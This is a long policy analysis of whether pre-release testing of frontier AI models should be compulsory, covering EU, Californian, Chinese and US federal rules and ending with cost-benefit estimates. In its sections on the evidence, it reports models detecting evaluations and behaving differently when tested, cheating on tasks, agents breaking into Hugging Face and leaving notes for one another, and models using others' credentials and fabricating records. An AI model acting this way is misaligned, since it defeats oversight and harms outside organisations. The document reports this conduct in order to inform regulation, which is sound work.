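OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act still applied to Meta. This is the main difference from the Seoul commitments, which placed no duty on companies that stayed out.

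The EU's arrangement is a fairly good answer to the argument that statutes go out of date. The law requires testing but leaves the methods to a code of practice, which experts can rewrite without a vote in the European Parliament. But the code allows up to two years between reviews, and the British government's hardest hacking test lasted for one round of models.

Its biggest weakness is secrecy. The full reports go to the AI Office, and signatories need to publish summaries only if doing so would help reduce systemic risk. Customers may therefore learn less about a model from disclosures required by European law than from the company's own publicity. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the AI Office reads the reports closely.

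### California's "trust but verify"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, when they use outside evaluators, and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. It does not require them to run any particular test. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

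The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which European law covers much less clearly. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, which partly addresses the worry that legal duties make companies less candid.

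No California official examines a model before release or can block its release. The attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes nothing, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators face an "evidence dilemma" because they may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because companies have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some means of checking the companies' claims.

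On this view, SB 53 is a way of finding out what a stronger law should contain. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step and say it shouldn't be the last. They want California to build up its supply of evaluators, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. (Several contributors have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

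The parts of the law that rely on developers' word are further along than the parts that check it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

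The dispute shows how much the wording matters when a company writes the rules it must follow. Researchers who graded safety frameworks in 2025 had already found many commitments too vague to check. Such vagueness is embarrassing under a voluntary regime, and SB 53 makes it useful as a legal defence as well. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep its framework short and general, unless the attorney general or a court begins to reject vague ones.

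Incident reporting under SB 53 has a more obvious gap, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but that part excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the best-known AI accident of the year. The summary of the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists loss of control without requiring an injury, which is a better definition.

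### New York and Illinois

Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that know more than its staff do, but few of its staff are likely to know much about testing AI.

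Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028, according to a summary of a blog post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam (Tam, in *United States*). It would be the first American state to make annual outside audits of frontier developers compulsory. If developers are to choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois could face the problem found in the Gujarat experiment, and it has about a year to deal with this before the audits begin. Connecticut chose a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

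The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of a wider consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. That consensus was easy to reach partly because the largest developers were already publishing them, so it is weaker evidence that legislators would agree to require anything the companies don't already do, such as letting officials test a model before release.

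### China's test before launch

China has the oldest compulsory test, in force since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and the internet regulator reviews the result and may test the service. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

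The technical document TC260-003, from February 2024, set numerical requirements for the assessment, and China turned it into a national standard in 2025. The company writes banks of questions covering 31 kinds of risk, then draws a random sample from each.

| Type of question | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on all the risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
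| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model that refused everything would do well on the second row but fail on the third. An AI safety test could copy this design, since blocking every question about chemistry is an easy way to look safe.

Most of the 31 risks are about what the model tells its users. Eight concern threats to "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. Others include false advertising, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. TC260-003 tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon, but it sets no test for any of these. Companies that use a model only internally don't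 need the assessment.

The pass marks also suit offensive speech better than dangerous abilities. A regulator can tolerate a model that fails to refuse 5% of requests for rude jokes, but probably not one that fails as often when asked for help with nerve agents. If each attempt is independent, someone who asked such a model 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

Even so, China has shown that a state can run compulsory testing on a large scale. Its internet regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. CAISI managed about two a month. China's task was easier, because companies did much of the work and the government knew which answers it wanted, whereas nobody has a similar list of right answers for testing a model's ability to attack a power grid.

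### Speed

The four laws took very different lengths of time to produce a duty on developers.

| Law | First proposed | First duty on frontier developers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |

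China was quick because its regulators issued the rules themselves, without a vote in the legislature. California's figure depends on the starting date. The state took nearly two years if the count begins with the introduction of SB 1047, a tougher bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. But SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and its author added the duty to publish frameworks only in July 2025, six months before the law took effect. The EU's first draft, written before ChatGPT existed, had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the legislative process.

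Voluntary measures were faster than any of the Western laws. American agencies had two months to design the June order's testing framework, and the six signatories of the accord have three months to hire an auditor. These measures also demand less, so a better comparison would be how long it takes until outsiders know that a company has tested its models properly, which the accord hasn't achieved yet either.

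Delays often continue after a law passes. The Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The EU's wider technical standards are much further behind. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025 for the Act's "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the duties that depended on them.

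High-risk uses are a separate part of the Act, but American legislators should note that a law relying on unwritten standards can leave companies with a deadline and no guidance on how to meet it. The Code of Practice largely avoided this problem because a small group of experts wrote it in under a year, without needing every national standards body to agree.

### Cost

Estimates of what these laws cost vary mostly because analysts disagree about what companies would have done anyway. The best example is a 2021 argument about the EU's high-risk rules. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new technology regulation, estimated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He drew on a study for the European Commission that put the extra cost at up to 17% of investment in a high-risk system.

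Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's study, replied that Mueller had misused it. The 17% figure was for a company that did none of the required work already, such as testing its data or keeping records, and the rules would cover only a minority of AI systems. They were defending their own research, but their point is sound, because a law's cost includes only the additional work it causes.

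This additional cost has probably been small so far for frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing models and publishing frameworks before any law required it, and SB 53 added some reports, some legal review and a quarterly summary. A compulsory wait before release could cost far more, but no Western law in force imposes one, so these laws provide no evidence of what it would cost.

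By the same reasoning, if a law costs companies little because they were already doing what it requires, its supporters can't also claim that it changed the companies' conduct much.

### Whether companies behaved differently

The number of published safety frameworks is a poor measure of the AI Act's effect, because companies that signed the code could comply by sending their frameworks to the AI Office without publishing them. Among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the number stayed the same between May and December 2025, although the EU's duties began in August.

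xAI is a more promising case for the law. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline. It then published one in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and a few weeks after it had signed the code's safety chapter. That is what one would expect to see if the law had worked. But critics had also spent the summer attacking xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report, so embarrassment could explain the timing too. The framework also had the gap that the Future of Life Institute later criticised, so the law may have helped to get a document out of xAI without getting a good one.

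Anthropic's conduct is less encouraging. In December 2025 it published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its pause pledge from the voluntary policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, and would not have done so even if the pledge had been in the legal framework, because Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change with a justification within 30 days. That requirement does stop a developer from abandoning a commitment quietly, as Anthropic had said.

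A company that keeps two documents can also put its modest promises in the one that carries penalties and its ambitious promises in the one that doesn't. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would.

SB 53 had been in force for six months, and OpenAI had a published framework, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One failure doesn't prove that the law is useless, but the law played little part in the response. OpenAI paused its training without a legal order, and California's attorney general sued under much older laws.

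China's rules probably had the clearest effect, because a service that fails the assessment can't legally launch. Chinese chatbots routinely avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But Chinese internet companies had censored political material for years before 2023, so even here it's hard to tell how much the assessment added.

Researchers could measure the effect of SB 53 better by tracking how long companies take to publish safety reports. If late and missing reports, like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in 2025, disappeared after January 2026 at companies above the $500 million revenue threshold but not at smaller ones, the law would be much of the reason. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of incident reports in 2027. Given what happened in 2026, a summary with no incidents would suggest that the law's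 definition of an incident is too narrow.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Members of Congress were meanwhile writing bills that go well beyond disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that Congress has produced many AI bills but made little progress toward enacting them. Still, the FRONTIER Act reached the House in July 2026, seven weeks after the 269-page discussion draft it grew out of. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

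By early December, four bills had proposed different versions of mandatory evaluation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and MeriTalk describes the fourth, the American AI Security Act.

| Bill | Who tests | Power to block a model | Stage and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the agency misses its deadline | Introduced 10 November; the Commerce Department must write regulations |
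| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Revision outlined 19 November; the July version gave officials 180 days for the main rules |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators working inside companies | The commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model | Draft text released 2 December; emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
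| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Announced 3 December |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the strict sense. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. That is fair if the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June amounted to licensing. The American AI Security Act is narrower. The NSA would look only for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model that escaped its developer's control for other reasons might pass.

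Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. The Hugging Face accident happened before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. As in the two-developer game, liability would give a careless developer a reason to test even where officials never check. The testing body could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research.

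The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the sponsors' outline as summarised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so these provisions could change.

The SAFE AI Act's most serious weakness is its 18-month wait. If the bill became law in February 2027, most of its measures would start in August 2028. But a shorter wait would not create trained evaluators, secure laboratories or agreed tests, and CAISI's present budget would pay for little of the work if its staff had to work inside every large developer. Congress could help by funding these preparations now, before the legal duties are settled, since a voluntary regime would need the same people.

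During the wait, the commerce secretary would have little beyond emergency powers. In June, the same office used export law to take Anthropic's models off the market, in a letter that applied "until further notice". Clear limits on the emergency powers are therefore at least as important as the date the powers begin. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a useful model. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, the secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days unless renewed.

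A law's definitions can also make a strong power useless. The AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill in Congress, came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "structured testing". As drafted, the bill would probably not have applied to the break-in, an accident that began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

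### State laws and votes

Which federal bill passes may depend on whether it would replace state laws. Industry wants one national standard. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that senators were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws, given the government power to block unsafe models, and imposed a duty of care on AI companies.

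By December, Trahan had revised the proposal so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would also preserve stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Under this approach, if Congress set a weak minimum, Illinois could still require its audits, and researchers could compare developers' conduct before and after the audits begin. However, a company may have to satisfy several sets of rules with different deadlines for reporting incidents.

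Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

Public opinion has moved in favour of legislation. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question combined worries about dangerous models and electricity bills.

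Getting enough votes will be harder. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even united Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override. With every member voting, that would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators in addition to all the Democrats. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original FRONTIER Act, had not yet sponsored the new version.

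## The questions on which the two sides divide

People who agree about everything that happened in 2026 can still disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. Most of the disagreement comes down to five cruxes, questions whose answers would each move a reasonable person from one side to the other. On several of these questions, both sides could accept the same arrangement without first agreeing on the answer.

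### Are tests good enough to carry legal weight?

A licensing law makes sense only if officials can predict from test results roughly how a model will behave once people are using it. Supporters of voluntary testing can value tests and still oppose such a law if they think the results are too uncertain to justify stopping a sale.

The most serious recent doubt is that models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. These figures are probably an upper limit, because the researchers asked the question directly and a model doing a task may never consider it.

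Models may also recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs of this. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a November blog post by peralice (2026), reports a test of two Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The test was a couple of days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

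OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of whether six models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable programming work for real users, by 10 to 37 percentage points. One possible reason is that the models guessed they were in a test but misunderstood its purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

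Other studies find that suspecting a test has little effect on a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found no systematic influence on outcomes across all the models, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding such suspicions to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, changed the models' answers very little.

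A regulator could correct for a constant bias, but a bias that changes size and direction from one model to the next is much harder to correct and makes pass marks risky. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes against its users in 5% of test cases, when the limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often outside the test, its real rate is 25%, far over the limit.

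Tests that find a dangerous ability are more reliable than tests that find none. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has the ability to do so, however it interpreted the task. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate what models can do in cyber-attacks and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

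New models also become too capable for existing tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes a task in which the model had to make a program run 100 times faster and, in one setup, made it run 427 times faster. Because such tests could no longer rule out danger, Anthropic based its judgement about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 people. Evaluators can also disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk from the same model automating AI research was low enough.

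gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments. A law that recognised only a pass or a fail would have misclassified this inconclusive result.

A law could avoid most of these problems by treating good and bad results differently. Developers would have to allow the tests, and evaluators would report whether they found danger, found none, or could not tell, along with the test budget and any signs that the model recognised the test. If a second team reproduced a dangerous result, officials could act on it. A finding of no danger would never count as a certificate of safety, so strict licensing would have to wait for better tests. Supporters of mandates would get tests that developers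 couldn't refuse, and opponents would get protection from arbitrary pass marks.

Testing would also have to continue after release. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI "auditors" that search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these auditors caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. The auditors are good at finding problems, but their results don't show how often the problems occur in real use, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes.

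### Can the state do the work without capture or political misuse?

Compulsory government testing requires officials who understand the models as well as the developers do and who are independent of both the developers and the president. A sceptic can accept that testing works and still doubt that a particular government can provide such officials. Voluntary testing also requires competent officials, but a slow or biased tester does less damage if developers can withdraw.

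CAISI has the least money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's budget had been $10 million a year for three years. A House bill would double that. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. If an experienced evaluator cost $400,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 25 of them and leave nothing for computing.

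The European bodies are larger. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Even so, the EU AI Office may be too small for its legal duties. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts its two main enforcement units at 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. Senior posts have also been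 hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser.

Pay is part of the difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to government for "tours of duty". This would bring in people with recent experience, but an evaluator who expects to work for a developer afterwards has a reason not to offend it.

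Security clearances create another trade-off, because few outsiders can check a classified finding, but a tester without clearance may not know what a real attacker can already do. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the NSA to review models partly because it has many cleared staff. Lori Trahan, who sponsors the rival FRONTIER Act, thinks oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

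More money would not resolve concerns about political interference at CAISI. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to ask two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. By November, White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report to them informally, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared that officials would soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

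Ted Budd is a Republican, so this complaint does not come only from the president's opponents. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also recommends that Congress increase CAISI's funding and protect its work from political turnover.

All this happened to a voluntary testing body, so it doesn't show that a mandate causes political interference. A statute could forbid some of that interference, for instance by requiring the agency to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time. But a mandate would also give officials who are exposed to political pressure far more power over companies. The American record is a better argument for making the agency legally independent than for keeping testing voluntary, and a strong argument against creating a licensing power before that independence exists.

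One design would make testing compulsory but leave most of the work outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, a company could neither refuse testing nor choose a lenient evaluator. A small team of officials with security clearances would handle the classified parts. However, both companies and politicians would try to influence appointments to the clearinghouse's board.

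### Whom would a rule reach?

A government can force only the developers it can punish to have their models evaluated. Supporters of a mandate must therefore believe those developers build the models that matter most. Opponents can argue that a rule that doesn't cover foreign and freely downloadable models would slow careful companies and still leave attackers with the models they need.

UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which supports arguments on both sides. A law that covered only closed models would still catch a dangerous hacking ability when it first appeared, but within about half a year anyone might be able to download a model with similar ability. A 30-day review would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the closed models' lead.

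Those months are valuable if software companies and hospitals use them to repair their systems, so sharing test results with defenders is almost as important as running the test. A rule for closed models would achieve very little if the gap fell to a few weeks, but the case for one would be much stronger if the gap grew to two years. The measurement covers only hacking, and the gap in biology might be longer or shorter.

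The American voluntary framework reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, and a source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. The exemption for open-weight models leaves out the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, in Nolan's account, worry Washington most. The exemption may not help American open-weight developers either, since some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

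The same exemption would be worse under a mandate, because a developer could avoid the test by publishing its model's parameters, the one kind of release that nobody can undo.

Foreign open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers can ignore an American or British order. One approach is to restrict their use. MeriTalk describes another Gottheimer bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill could protect the government from hidden flaws in those models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one.

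Officials can test such models without permission once they are public, though the results may be less reliable than they used to be. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

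A rule could take account of which models are already available. Domestic developers would have to submit frontier models, open or closed, for testing before release, but a model no more dangerous than one anyone can already download could be released at once, because delaying it would protect nobody. Officials would test important foreign open-weight models within days of release and warn defenders about what they found. This would guarantee opponents of mandates that the rule would not hold back American models over dangers that downloadable models already pose. It would also close the open-weight loophole at home, where a legal duty can work.

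### Does danger begin before release?

Most proposals for testing, whether voluntary or mandatory, focus on the weeks before a model goes on sale, which makes sense if the main danger comes from customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

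METR describes three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Theft is especially hard to address with a test. A company can stop customers from misusing its model by withdrawing it from sale, but a thief can still take the stored parameters.

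METR's claim that harm can start before release was mostly a prediction in 2025. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports it, as do Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are weaker evidence about theft and staff misuse, because they involved neither.

A government test just before release, voluntary or mandatory, would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour back to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another. There were therefore about two months of warning signs, all inside the company's own systems. Close monitoring might have caught them, but a licence that OpenAI didn't yet need would not have.

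The American framework seems to have the timing wrong. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, not early versions. They also wanted companies to limit employees' access during the review, which could last up to 30 days. A company could therefore use a model freely for months, then have to restrict its own staff's access just before launch.

Anyone who thinks danger begins before a model is released should be dissatisfied with both release licensing and voluntary tests at release, so this question doesn't divide people neatly into supporters and opponents of mandates. The choice becomes who should watch the company. Supporters of voluntary oversight can reasonably say that only the developer's engineers see every version of a model, and that waiting for officials to approve each one would nearly halt research. Supporters of mandates reply that people outside the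 company bear some of the risk and currently have no right to know about it.

METR considers testing before release necessary but not enough. It recommends that companies also test models before using them widely in-house, secure them against theft, monitor them, and tell the public how they manage these risks. METR's warning against relying too much on tests before release deserves some extra weight because it tests models itself.

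Earlier tests carry their own risk, as UK AISI's July cyber evaluations showed. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

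A compromise could attach duties to particular steps instead of to every version. Before a company gave a new model broad access to its network, or let large numbers of agents use it, the company would run tests and keep the records. Outside evaluators could inspect the records and report serious problems without waiting for a release. No official would have to approve each step, so research could continue. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do part of this. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and would expand incident reporting.

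### Which error is worse, delay or a missed danger?

Reviewing models before release delays some harmless ones, but skipping review risks missing a dangerous one. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which mistake is worse, but a rough calculation shows what each of them must assume.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a compulsory review delays a model by a month and costs $0.5 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users. That would fit a model worth $6 billion a year. Suppose also that the model might cause $100 billion of harm, and that a review would have a 40% chance of preventing it. If p is the chance that an unreviewed release causes the harm, the review is worthwhile when

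p × 0.4 × $100 billion > $0.5 billion

So p must be above 1.25%, or one release in 80. At the early-2026 pace of two releases a month, that rate would mean one disaster about every three years if nobody tested anything. No AI disaster of that size has happened, but a run of safe releases is weak evidence that the risk is lower, and future models will be able to do more.

The calculation so far favours a mandate because it assumes that nobody would otherwise test the model. Suppose voluntary testing would prevent three-quarters of the harm that a compulsory review would prevent. The benefit of the mandate is then only the remaining quarter, so the break-even risk rises to 5%.

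That higher figure applies only if the compulsory review adds a second month of waiting. If most developers already wait a month for government testers by agreement, a law that requires the same review adds no delay for them. It affects only the releases of developers that would have refused, for which the break-even risk is again 1.25%. A mandate is therefore much easier to justify if it extends existing tests to companies that refuse them than if it adds another review for everyone.

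False alarms raise the cost. Suppose officials wrongly hold back 5% of harmless models, and each mistake costs another $4 billion. The average cost is $0.2 billion per harmless model, so the condition in the simplest case becomes

p × 0.4 × $100 billion > $0.5 billion + (1 − p) × $0.2 billion

| What the compulsory review adds | Break-even risk | With false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A review where there would be none | 1.25% | 1.7% |
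| A second review after voluntary testing | 5% | 6.9% |

The answers depend most on the least certain numbers. If the worst harm were $1 trillion, the simplest break-even would fall to 0.125%. If models' ability to recognise tests cut the review's chance of success from 40% to 10%, the break-even would rise to 5%. Someone who expects extreme harm from AI will therefore accept a review that works badly, while someone who expects moderate harm will want proof that it works well.

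Both sides should want faster reviews. At 24 releases a year, the hypothetical cost of delay is $12 billion, or about $400 million for each day of the average review. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to Obernolte's $100 million would pay for itself if it shortened the average review by six hours. Even if the real cost of delay were a tenth of that, the increase would be worthwhile if it saved two or three days per review.

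Screening would also lower the break-even. If every frontier model went through a week of automated tests, costing about $0.12 billion per model, and only one in ten went on to the full month's review, the average cost would fall to about $0.17 billion. Even if the screening missed a quarter of the dangerous models, the simplest break-even would be about 0.6%, less than half the original figure.

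The law would also need a rule for when officials miss the deadline. Gottheimer's bill lets the developer release the model, which protects companies from a slow agency but could let a dangerous model through because the agency was understaffed. A better rule would allow release at the deadline if screening had found no serious danger, and require a short extension, subject to a judge's approval, if it had found a grave one.
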